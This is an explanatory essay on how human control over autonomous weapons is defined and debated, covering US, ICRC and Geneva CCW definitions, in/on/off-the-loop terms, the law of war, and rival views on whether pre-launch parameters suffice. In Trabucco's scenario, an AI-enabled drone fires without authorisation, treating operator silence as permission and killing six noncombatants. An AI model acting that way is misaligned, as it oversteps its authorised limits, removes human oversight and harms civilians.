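# Human purpose and control in autonomous weapons, in today's systems and in future ones

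## What an autonomous weapon is, and how human control over it is described

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human decisions once a person has activated it. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, mostly for narrow jobs such as shooting down incoming missiles or hunting for radar stations. Drones and image-recognition software have since widened the range of jobs. Governments have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members decide by consensus. Philosophers, lawyers and military officers also debate it, and much of the disagreement is about the connection between the person who launches such a weapon and what it hits.

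The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s, detects enemy radar transmitters and destroys them. Suppose an officer launches one towards a stretch of enemy territory, expecting air-defence radars to be operating there. The drone circles for an hour without picking up a signal. Then a radar crew switches on its set, the drone's software matches the signal, and the drone dives into the antenna. The officer decided that radars in that area should be destroyed, but did not know that this radar existed, where it stood or when the strike would come. People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about whether the officer or the machine chose the target.

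### The definitions

Most writers start from the US Department of Defense's definition. Its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), under which the US armed forces develop and use these weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 edition had "a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported when it came out, but the meaning is the same because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. The wording may change again, since a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

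The Pentagon's 2023 glossary also defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. One particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a general class of targets does not, nor does a type, such as a given model of tank. An officer who sends a drone after air-defence radars in an area has named only a type, so under the American definitions the drone, not the officer, selects the target. If the officer had picked out one radar beforehand, the weapon would count as semi-autonomous, even if it steered itself there.

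The boundary between a human selecting a target and a weapon selecting it is not always clear. In Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Noah Tan imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, the directive does not settle whether they are still attacking the group that a human selected or have started choosing tanks for themselves.

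Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, has defined autonomous weapons as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The ICRC says such a weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a generalised target profile, so the user, like the officer with the Harpy, does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where.

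The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) worked in Geneva from 2024 to 2026 on a draft known as the rolling text. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers any functionally integrated combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A sub-paragraph adds that a system still falls under the description when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors the talks, this addition came about after the chair put the word "identify" back into the definition and some delegations worried that it would narrow the scope. Without the sub-paragraph, a state could have argued that its officers had already "identified" the target when they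 loaded the signal of an enemy radar, and that its weapon was therefore not autonomous.

The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026 with a differently worded definition. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes it as covering weapons and components "operating together" that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result and without a human operator intervening. The ICRC (2026) had called the definition in the preceding draft "workable and principled" and urged states not to weaken it.

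None of these definitions mentions AI. A radar receiver and a list of signals are enough to meet them, and Tan thinks the Harpy arguably met the American one three decades ago. Read literally, the American definition would even cover landmines, because a mine, once armed, explodes under whoever steps on it, but the Pentagon lists mines as an exception. The definitions also cover much more sophisticated weapons, such as the Russian V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to attack), which reportedly uses AI to perceive, select and engage targets where jamming has cut the radio link. An autonomous weapon can therefore be simple or sophisticated, and an objection that applies only to AI, such as the opacity of neural networks, is not an objection to autonomous weapons as a class.

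One difficulty with the new Geneva wording is the word "capable". Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole attack by itself, but Tan cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that an operator must approve each strike. The Pentagon would treat a weapon used this way as semi-autonomous, because it defines that category by what the system is intended to do. Under a test of capability, the same drone looks autonomous however it is used.

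The other difficulty is deciding which equipment counts as part of the weapon. Earlier drafts required functional integration, which Sari reads as excluding equipment that only helps, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery that could fire without it. The new phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a network, one sensor may detect a possible target, a computer elsewhere may validate it, and the nearest launcher may fire, in a combination that nobody fixed in advance. The chair of the group maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one, but Sari doubts this. CSIS would go further and treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system itself.

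### From a purpose to a strike

Many decisions come between a government's reason for fighting and an explosion, and a machine takes over only some of them. The table follows an invented version of the radar case through all ten steps, and it uses two military terms. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state, which lets subordinates act when their orders don't cover the situation. Rules of engagement are the orders that state when and against what troops may use force.

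| Step | In the radar case | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Political aim | Halt an invasion of a border province | Government |
| Commander's intent | Open a safe corridor for friendly aircraft by dawn | Commander |
| Rules of engagement | Attack military radars only, and none inside the town | Commander, within limits from the government |
| Class of target | Air-defence radars, recognised by their signals | Planning staff |
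| Area and time | A box 20 km by 10 km, for two hours | Planning staff |
| Launch | The drone leaves its canister | Officer |
| Detection | A signal reaches the receiver | Machine |
| Selection | The signal matches a stored one; of two radars, the drone takes the stronger | Machine |
| Engagement | The drone dives and explodes | Machine |
| Termination | With no match after two hours, the drone destroys itself | Machine, on a condition that people set; also an operator, if a radio link allows an abort |

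People settle every row down to the launch. The machine then handles detection, selection and engagement, and usually shares termination with people. Even with identical hardware, how much choice this leaves the machine depends heavily on the class of target and on the area and time, which are set in two rows above the launch. The machine has very little to select if the area is one kilometre wide, the drone has ten minutes and intelligence officers are confident that the area holds a single radar. But if the area is a province, the drone has a day and the class is "military vehicles", most of what matters about the strike is still undecided when the officer launches.

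The table has no row for the weapon's developers. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, divides the life of an autonomous weapon into design and development, operational planning, and tactical planning and engagement, and finds human decisions at each stage. Developers set the limits within which the software behaves. In the radar case, the staff officer ticks "air-defence radar", but engineers decided years earlier which signals count as one. Planners then decide whether to use the weapon in a given place. Trabucco thinks this stage deserves more attention, because an empty desert or most of the open sea does not pose the risks to civilians that a city does.

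The Pentagon's glossary has another entry that bears on whose strike it was. It defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets". Under the American definitions, then, the machine selects the target, but whether the engagement was unintended depends on what people intended. A target can therefore be selected by a machine in an engagement that its commander intended. Much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether this combination makes sense.

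### In, on and off the loop

A more popular way to describe human control is by a person's position relative to the "loop" of finding, choosing and striking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until someone approves that engagement. With a human on the loop, the weapon proceeds by itself while someone watches and can override it. With the human off the loop, nobody can intervene after launch. Tan matches the first position roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and the second to what it calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The American scheme therefore counts a weapon as autonomous even when a supervisor can stop it.

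Labels such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe how a weapon is used at least as much as the weapon itself. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive described a practice that puts the operator in the loop. Switching from one to the other may require changing only a line in the standing orders.

The three positions also do not form a clear scale. A soldier who fires a homing missile at a particular tank has chosen that tank, which suggests being in the loop, but may be unable to call the missile back, which suggests being off it. The positions describe when a person can step in but leave out how much that person had already decided, which matters more for the dispute about purpose.

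Trabucco opens with a scenario that shows another way the labels can mislead. An AI-enabled Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and asks its operators to authorise a strike. The operator is still deliberating when, with one second left, the drone fires without an answer and kills six noncombatants. The operator seems to be in the loop because the drone requests authorisation, but is only on the loop because the drone treats silence as permission.

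### Command and control

Military doctrine separates "command" from "control", although soldiers use the words together so often that they have become a single term. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) sets out the Australian version of the distinction. Command consists of responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Control is narrower. It is the authority a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate organisations, and it concerns carrying out orders.

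Commanders can control execution tightly or loosely. Under mission command, the looser approach, leaders state their intent, the outcome they want and the risk they will accept, and subordinates choose the means. Hepworth and colleagues trace it to the Prussian army, which called it *Auftragstaktik*. NATO has adopted it as its command philosophy, although its members practise it quite differently. Mission command cannot work without a commander's intent, because a subordinate who has lost contact has little else to guide their decisions.

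A pilot who flies a drone by joystick controls it in the everyday sense. The officer who launched the Harpy gave up that kind of control at launch but kept the responsibility, authority and accountability of command. Diplomats who demand "human control" may mean either, and some of the disagreement in Geneva comes from this ambiguity. Hepworth and colleagues think command is the better requirement as machines grow more capable, which raises the question of whether a machine can take the place of a human subordinate.

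### Three rules of the law of war

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. The GGE on LAWS agreed on this and agreed that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". Most of the legal argument is about three of the law's rules.

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A gun crew may shell an enemy battery but not the school across the road.
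- Proportionality: attackers must hold back if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Destroying one parked army lorry does not justify bringing down the full apartment block beside it.
- Precautions: those who plan and carry out an attack must do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians, and must call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful. A pilot who sees a bus drive onto the bridge waits until it has crossed.

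Each rule requires something different of the officer with the Harpy. The drone may do fairly well on distinction, because a military radar gives off a distinctive signal. But the signal is the same if the radar crew has parked beside a clinic, and the drone has no sensor that could detect the clinic. Someone has to consider that possibility before launch, because nobody is weighing the risk to civilians during the hour that follows. The duty to call off an attack is also awkward to apply, because it presupposes someone able to notice that the facts have changed.

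### How "meaningful human control" arrived, and what replaced it

The phrase "meaningful human control", which has dominated the debate, dates from 2013. That year Article 36, a small British campaigning organisation named after the provision of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to review the legality of new weapons, published a paper on British policy towards unmanned systems. It asked the government to "commit to, and elaborate, meaningful human control over individual attacks", as quoted by Masoud Zamani in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025). A page later, it asked Britain to strengthen its commitment not to develop weapons that could attack without such control. Zamani finds the two uses confusing, since meaningful human control is first a standard that governments should work out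 and apply to attacks, and then the line between permitted and forbidden weapons.

By Trabucco's account, the group's paper described human control in three elements. The people responsible for an attack need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting an object as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. A human operator should start the attack by a positive action. And those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the consequences. Trabucco finds this a weak definition, and two of the objections seem right. The law already requires attackers to inform themselves, so the first element adds little. Accountability applies after an attack and doesn't affect how the weapon behaves during it. The remaining element, the positive action, would rule out most autonomous weapons, and the case for human control over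 each individual attack depends on it.

The phrase spread anyway, and by May 2014 it was a leading term in the CCW discussions. Its vagueness probably helped, because governments that wanted a ban could endorse it, as could those that wanted better training. One contributor to the early work later explained that it had meant a set of processes and rules, "rather than physical control over weapons systems", but many of its supporters understood it differently. In submissions to the UN Secretary-General in 2024, states were still listing its elements, including sufficient information about the weapon and its surroundings, the power to limit its targets, area and duration, and the ability to interrupt it.

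The United States never accepted the term. It argued that a focus on control would "obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges", and that no fixed level of human judgement suits every context, since a computer may perform some functions better than a person. Its own directive uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The forum works by consensus, so a US objection is enough to keep a phrase out of the text.

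So the drafters in Geneva looked for a compromise. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports "context-appropriate human control and judgement" in the rolling text of November 2024, and by December 2025 this had become "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control", and "context-appropriate" reflects the American point that how much is appropriate varies. But Varella (2025), in *Make It or Break It*, describes delegations at the September 2025 session still debating what the phrase meant.

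The final report of September 2026 changed the phrase again, to "control and human judgment". In that order, "human" describes only the judgment, so the phrase could be read as leaving open who or what exercises the control. According to the United Nations automatic transcript of the discussion, Greece preferred the earlier wording but could support the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey put on record its understanding that the words create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. The older phrase, "meaningful human control", is still used outside the negotiations, for example in the full title of the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November.

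## The view that an autonomous weapon carries out its user's purpose

An officer makes no more decisions about an attack after launching a Harpy drone. Some philosophers, military lawyers and governments think the officer's earlier decisions are enough for the drone to carry out the officer's purpose. They argue that the officer has already decided what the drone will search for, where, and for how long, so any radar it destroys is one the officer meant to destroy. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) gives the fullest defence of this view in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, which deals with weapons that nobody can guide or recall after launch.

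Wood argues that an autonomous weapon runs a program that turns sensor readings into behaviour, and never decides anything. Wood compares it to a thermostat, which someone can set to 72°F and leave to switch the heating on and off all day without anyone thinking that the thermostat now chooses the temperature. Wood then imagines a thermostat that senses how warm its owner feels and learns to allow for thick sweaters and sunshine. One day the owner wears a sweater to work, the thermostat cools the office, and a visitor with a medical condition suffers as a result. In Wood's view, the thermostat was under control the whole time, and the owner forgot about the visitor while there was still time to change the setting.

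The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the Geneva talks, applies similar reasoning to weapons already in service. The HARM missile and the SMArt 155 artillery shell are programmed to sense certain categories of target and guide themselves to them. The United States argues that when such a weapon "selects" a matching target, its sensors and software are carrying out the intentions of the forces that fired it, and no decision passes from a person to the machine. It also argues that the weapon carries out those intentions better than an unguided one would.

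The claim that machines don't decide does not by itself show that a strike carried out the user's purpose. Suppose a drone's software mistakes an ambulance for a radar truck, and the drone hits it. The machine did not decide to hit the ambulance, but neither did the officer who launched the drone, and perhaps nobody did. To show that the strike carried out the officer's purpose, one must show that the officer's choices before launch determined, closely enough, what the weapon would hit.

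### Narrowing what can happen

Wood describes two ways of doing this, operational constraints and targeting parameters. Operational constraints are limits on where, when, for how long and with what payload a weapon may act. The hardware sets some of these limits. A drone that carries one grenade cannot bring down a multi-storey building, and a drone with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. The user can set others in the plan, by choosing a place without civilians or a time when they will be indoors, and by programming the weapon to shut itself down an hour after launch.

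Targeting parameters are the sensor signatures or features that an object must match before the weapon will attack it. A user can choose which sensors count, set a confidence threshold, or load a list of markings that the weapon must never strike. The user can also require several recognition programs, each using a different sensor, to agree before the weapon fires. These settings narrow what the weapon could do, though they don't put a person in or on the loop. Wood argues that the narrower this range is, the more closely the weapon carries out its user's will.

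UNIDIR (2022), the UN's disarmament research institute, lists three kinds of control now widely accepted in the debate: control over the weapon's parameters, over the environment of use, and through human-machine interaction during use. Wood holds that control over parameters and environment can be enough without any interaction.

### The tank and the bulldozer

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses millimetre-wave radar, acoustic sensors and seismic sensors to find heavy vehicles with powerful engines. It can reliably tell a tank from a car, but it cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer or a large farm machine, which are also heavy and loud. In the example, an officer wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and has this weapon to do it.

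Since the weapon cannot tell tanks from bulldozers, the officer has to make sure there are no bulldozers where it is used. An active construction site nearby will probably rule the weapon out. Farmland is too risky during working hours, but may be acceptable at night, when the farmers have gone home and the enemy's tanks are still there. Within those limits, "loud, heavy and the right shape" is a good enough description of a tank, because nothing else in the square should fit it.

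The officer can also adjust the sensors. Tanks on soft ground hardly shake it, so a weapon that required a seismic match would let real tanks pass, and the officer may reasonably switch that sensor off. Where tanks and bulldozers mix, a camera would help, though less so in fog or smoke. These choices take local knowledge that the weapon doesn't have. At harvest time, for instance, farmers often drive combines through the night, and an officer who relied on darkness to keep civilian vehicles away in August could send the weapon into a field full of loud, heavy vehicles.

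Suppose the officer takes every sensible precaution and the weapon hits a bulldozer anyway. Wood says the weapon was still under meaningful human control, and compares it to a grenade. A soldier throws one into a building the enemy is firing from, wanting to hit only the enemy but knowing that civilians might be inside. If a civilian dies, nobody concludes that the soldier had no control over the grenade. People control what they set in motion even though they never fully control the outcome. The risk the officer accepts depends on the weapon's error rates, which only testing can establish.

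In a companion article, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), Wood argues that the rule of distinction mainly governs attacks rather than weapons. A weapon that confuses tanks with bulldozers is therefore not unlawful in itself, though sending it to a building site may be. Using it there could still be lawful if destroying the tanks mattered enough, no more discriminating weapon were available, and the expected harm to civilians were not excessive.

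The same article discusses a harder case, in which five to ten civilians usually work among the soldiers in an enemy command centre in a city. Wood supposes that the building is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed quadcopter would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because its software sometimes misidentifies a cleaner's mop as a rifle or a telephone receiver as a pistol. One might object that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, whereas the drone selects the cleaner as a target and shoots. Wood replies that the attacker is a person, who in both cases aims at the command centre and expects some civilians to die there, though fewer with the drone.

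This reply works because the building is itself a military objective. The United States relies on the same feature when it likens an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex to artillery fire on that complex. The comparison with a bomb helps much less in grid square D-14. The square is countryside, most of which nobody may attack, so each strike there depends on whether the object that matched really is a tank.

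### Policy loop and firing loop

Sean Welsh offered terms for describing control before launch in The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* (2016). He distinguishes the policy loop, which produces a weapon's targeting rules, from the firing loop, in which the weapon applies them. The familiar labels in, on and off the loop describe the firing loop. America's Patriot air-defence system selects targets by rules that programmers have keyed in and, according to Welsh, fires only when a person presses a button. Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, can fire unless a person aborts. Nobody approves or aborts the explosion of a mine. People write the rules for all three weapons, whereas Skynet, in the *Terminator* films, has people in neither loop.

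Wood adopts the distinction and concludes that the policy loop is the one that matters for meaningful human control. Welsh's article in The Conversation does not go that far. It recommends keeping people in both loops wherever the pace of battle permits, with exceptions for anti-tank and naval mines. But it proposes an outright ban only on machines that no longer have people in the policy loop.

A 2018 post on the ICRC's law blog, which does not represent the organisation's position, places human control earlier still, when people write the software. Under the heading "Autonomous control is human control", it argues that a commander deciding between a manual and an autonomous weapon is choosing between a human decision made live and a decision process that humans defined earlier. The post concedes that the kind of decision may change. Some operators will choose individual targets much as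 they would with a manual weapon, while others will make "only broader, more policy-like decisions" and leave the individual targets to the software.

A reader of the post asked whether a programmer's choice of software architecture corresponds to the judgement that a particular object is a military objective. The engineers who built the tank recogniser had tanks in general in mind and knew nothing about D-14 or its harvest. The officer may know the square well but have only a vague idea of how the recogniser works. Such a weapon reflects plenty of human purpose, but nobody can predict what it will do in that square tonight. The view therefore holds only if the user understands both the weapon and the ground.

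### What the user has to know

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, try to say how much understanding is enough. They look at how people control the weapons they already use, and find three elements:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
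- Designers have built and tested the weapon, and operators have trained on it, so that people can control its use effectively.

Horowitz and Scharre illustrate the lack of control with a person in a room who must press a button that fires a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on. The person fires every shot but knows nothing about the targets or the consequences. A fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range also depends entirely on sensors and computers, and may have only seconds to act. But the pilot knows how the missile behaves and judges whether this shot is right, so they consider the pilot in control even if nobody can recall the missile.

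No single person needs to know everything about an attack. One officer may choose the target and another release the weapon, and each is responsible for their own part. Horowitz and Scharre reject a stricter standard from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, which would require a commander to have full awareness of the target area and a means of aborting the attack quickly. They say soldiers have lacked that kind of awareness since at least the invention of the catapult. Wood objects more sharply that some versions of "meaningful human control" are bans in disguise.

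The three elements don't settle the case of the Harpy, however, because its officer knows the type of target and the area but not the particular radar. Whether that is "enough" depends on the level at which people must exercise control. Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether that level is the rules of engagement, the individual attack, or the design of the weapon.

### Mines, shells and fire-and-forget missiles

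Wood argues that if control had to be direct or simultaneous, it would be inherently wrong to plant anti-tank mines, fire long-range artillery or launch fire-and-forget missiles, which home in on a target without further help. Few people believe that these acts are inherently wrong. The comparison shows that a user can control a weapon without being able to call it back.

The comparison with older weapons shows less about who chose the target. A gunner picks the spot where the shell should land, and a fighter pilot picks the aircraft that the missile will chase. A soldier who lays a mine picks neither the vehicle it will hit nor the moment, but the mine stays where the soldier put it. The user of a drone that searches an area for a type of target doesn't pick the specific target or the moment either, and the drone moves. The SMArt 155 is a closer precedent because it also senses a category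 of target, but it searches only a small patch of ground as it falls.

Mines are also an awkward precedent because they can outlast their user's purpose. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, largely because they go on killing civilians long after a war. Cook (2019), in *Taming Killer Robots*, blames more than 600,000 Soviet mines for over 23,000 deaths in Afghanistan since 1979. A soldier might have buried one in 1983 to protect a road. If it kills a shepherd twenty years later, the mine has worked as its makers intended, but the soldier's purpose ended when the army went home.

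Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, thinks that autonomous weapons are fundamentally different from all earlier weapons, and proposes a three-factor test of whether one is under meaningful human control. Time is the gap between the loss of direct human control and the last moment the weapon could strike. Geography covers the size of the area and what is in it. Discernment is the weapon's ability to distinguish the right target, in the right circumstances, from everything else. A weapon that does badly on one or two factors has to make up for it on the rest. The table gives Cook's three examples and adds Wood's anti-tank weapon.

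| Weapon | Time | Geography | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | No limit | A few feet for each mine, but minefields cover large areas | None: a soldier, a child or a goat will set it off |
| AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile | Several minutes | Within about 100 km of launch, high in the air | Follows one designated aircraft |
| ACTUV, a US project for a crewless submarine hunter | Up to 90 days | Potentially huge stretches of ocean | Unknown when Cook wrote |
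| Wood's anti-tank weapon | A few hours at night | One grid square, away from building sites | Tells tanks from cars but not from bulldozers |

The missile passes easily. Anti-personnel mines will probably fail unless soldiers lay them where no civilians go, as in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, and remove them afterwards. The submarine hunter falls in between. Cook suggests improving its score by having it contact an operator regularly, shrinking its patrol area or narrowing its target description. Wood's weapon scores well on time and geography, which makes up for its difficulty with bulldozers.

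The sliding scale partly answers Amoroso and Tamburrini's (2019) complaint that attempts to define human control usually fail because they apply one formula to every weapon and every use. They call a Dutch proposal, under which commanders exercise control at the planning stage, overly permissive. But Cook's test doesn't weight its factors or set a passing score, and Cook expects critics to say that states would exploit the grey area. The test also excuses a long absence of human control if the machine's discernment is good, so a navy could pass by buying better sensors while its officers decided less.

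A long operation weakens the weapon's tie to its user's purpose because the facts the officer relied on go out of date. Little changes during a missile's flight, but in 90 days the two sides may agree a ceasefire. The United States accepts that even a strike on an authorised target can be "unintended" if the situation has changed significantly since the authorisation, and gives a ceasefire as an example. Pentagon rules therefore require designers to build weapons that complete an engagement within a time that fits the commander's intentions. If a weapon cannot do so, it must break off or ask an operator for further input. A wider area has a similar effect because it contains more things that nobody considered beforehand and that might match the target description.

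Target classes that sensors can't easily identify may be the most serious problem. A military radar's signal nearly defines the target, and a tank's profile comes close, but enemy fighters in ordinary clothes have no such signature. For wars against such fighters, Wood suggests the cautious rule of treating everyone as a civilian until they use a weapon against friendly troops or protected people, which software can often recognise. Someone who acts as a lookout, directs mortar fire by phone or buries a roadside bomb may also be a lawful target, but a weapon that followed the rule usually could not attack them.

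A commander who wants to stop all of these people will be tempted to loosen the rule, perhaps to include anyone carrying a gun. Where civilians also carry guns, the rule would then cover people the commander does not want to kill. With tanks, the user can choose a place and time in which the sensors will pick out only the targets the user wants to attack. This is much harder when fighters and civilians live in the same streets.

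Cook also worries about speed, and about automated systems that react to one another. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. US regulators traced the start of the crash to an automated sale that took 20 minutes instead of the usual several hours. They found that high-frequency trading programs then reacted to the sale. Other investigators blamed a London trader for manipulating the programs. On the regulators' account, each program could have followed its owner's rules and still helped cause a crash that none of the owners wanted.

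### What the view takes for granted

Wood assumes that states, companies and soldiers act in good faith and try to obey the law, because no standard of control would restrain people who ignore all rules. This assumption is fair, but it leaves out more ordinary failings, such as an officer under pressure who enlarges the search area or trusts last month's map. Wood would say that such an officer is negligent but still in control. Someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun, though not where the bullets land.

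That makes control too easy to have. The person with the gun has no purpose concerning whatever the bullets hit, so control in this weak sense cannot show that a weapon carries out anyone's purpose. Elsewhere Wood sets a stricter standard, requiring users to be competent, able to foresee reasonably well what the weapon will do, and able to limit it. This standard supports the view that the weapon carries out its user's purpose, but officers can fail to meet it.

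Users must also know the weapon's limits. The plan for D-14 works because somebody discovered the problem with bulldozers. If the weapon also confuses tanks with some other machine and no test has revealed it, the officer cannot plan around the fault. Opaque AI makes such surprises more likely. Wood thinks this unpredictability may breach the law, because users may be unable to limit the weapon's effects, but denies that it removes their control.

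Finally, Wood excludes weapons that go on learning in the field. If a weapon's criteria for recognising a tank changed after launch, the officer would have set limits for a weapon that now worked differently. The clever thermostat also learns in use, so it is a worse model for a weapon than it first appears. When readers raised the point, the ICRC blog post's author was more permissive and thought that developers could restrict in advance what a weapon might learn, but was undecided on whether a weapon would need a new legal review each time it learned something significant.

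### Will-extending and will-offloading systems

Wood distinguishes will-extending systems, which carry out a decision that a person has made, from will-offloading systems, which take over the decision. Wood worries more about will-offloading systems. The main example is decision-support software, which analyses intelligence or proposes targets but cannot attack anything.

The reason is that before launching an autonomous weapon, a person has to think through the engagement, including who might be nearby and what could go wrong, knowing there will be no second chance. With decision-support software, the machine's recommendation comes first, and people start their thinking from it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, then makes them likely to agree. If they come to trust the software more than themselves, Wood says, they end up as "meat-robots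 pressing buttons", much like the person in the room with the light bulb.

On this view, a weapon may carry out a human purpose even if nobody can recall it, and an officer's approval of a strike by hand does not guarantee that the strike carries one out. The United States similarly says that operators who reflexively approve a system's recommendations may control every aspect of the weapon and still exercise little judgement.

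Wood considers the objection that senior officers set the parameters of target-proposing software just as they do for an autonomous weapon. Wood replies that the planner of an autonomous attack clearly makes the decision, whereas people using decision-support software get involved only after it has produced an answer. This reply is less convincing than the rest of the case, because deference can also happen before a launch, if planning software suggests a search area and a target list and the officer accepts both with a click. Wood accepts that good design and training can prevent will-offloading in decision-support software, and that any system can become will-offloading if people treat it that way. Whether an anti-tank weapon extends an officer's will or offloads it could therefore depend on whether the officer studied D-14 for a week or accepted the default settings.

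## The view that a human must decide on each attack

Even if the officer did study D-14 for a week, chose sensible limits and sent the anti-tank weapon out at night, many campaigners, lawyers and philosophers would still deny that the officer chose a target. In their view, the officer chose a description ("loud, heavy and the right shape") and a place to apply it. They see the decision to destroy a particular vehicle at ten past three in the morning as a separate one, which no human made.

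Any description of a target leaves things out. The officer's description covers the noise and weight of a tank, but not a crew that may have climbed out to surrender or a farmer's family sheltering behind the hull. A soldier who saw these people would probably hold fire, but the weapon would strike anyway because nothing in its settings refers to them. The officer could add a rule for each case, but only after thinking of it. People who hold this view expect that there will always be cases nobody thought of, so they want someone to consider the actual target before the weapon strikes.

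### Why setting the parameters is not enough

Article 36, the British group behind the phrase "meaningful human control", developed the argument in reply to the UK Ministry of Defence. In 2011 the ministry had described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The ministry thought it "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, and said this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed distinction and proportionality. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) answers that people set some parameters for every mission, and that this "alone is clearly not sufficient human control". A standard that required only this would not exclude any weapon.

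The group also objected that the ministry treated proportionality as a hard problem that better software might one day solve. No formula determines how many civilian deaths are too many in an attack on a given bridge. Somebody has to make a moral judgement, and Article 36 thinks the law has authority partly because people who could break its rules keep choosing to follow them. Wood could accept this and reply that the officer makes the judgement while planning. Article 36 therefore also has to show why a judgement made in advance, about whatever the weapon might encounter, is not good enough.

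### One judgement for each attack

In a paper for the 2016 talks in Geneva, Richard Moyes, managing partner of the group Article 36, bases this view on the law of war (Article 36, 2016). Under Additional Protocol I, attackers must direct an attack at a specific military objective, weigh the advantage it offers at the time, and call the attack off if the facts turn out differently. The treaty gives these duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who can only be people. Moyes concludes that people must judge each attack separately. If a machine moves from one attack to the next by itself, no person makes that judgement, however accurate the machine's sensors are.

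Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, start from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding what is going on, does not substantively control the weapon. They infer that an autonomous weapon may not go on to another attack unless a human orders it to. A senior commander cannot satisfy this requirement by approving the operation as a whole, because a general who approves "destroy the enemy's armour in this province" may have approved hundreds of strikes that nobody has examined.

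Roff and Moyes agree with Horowitz and Scharre that having a human in the loop is not enough, since that person might only be pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Roff and Moyes want the person to know what outcome the attack is meant to achieve, how the weapon works and what is around the target, and to act while that information is still current. Their requirements for what happens afterwards are surprisingly loose. Something should be able to intervene in time, but it could be another system instead of a person, and "timely" could mean picoseconds or days.

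The weak point in the argument is the word "attack". Roff and Moyes accept that one attack may involve several uses of force against several objects, and they leave open how close together the objects must be and how long the attack may last. A salvo at a column of tanks is plainly one attack, but it is much less clear whether an hour's search of a valley for radars is, or a day's search of a province. Article 36 worries that autonomous weapons will push armed forces towards the broader reading. An officer assessing an attack limited to one street and ten minutes can allow for children walking home from school, but if the attack covers a whole district for a day, the officer can only guess how many people will be about. Moyes adds that national reviews of new weapons cannot prevent this, because the reviewers would be applying the same concept of an attack that the weapons are broadening.

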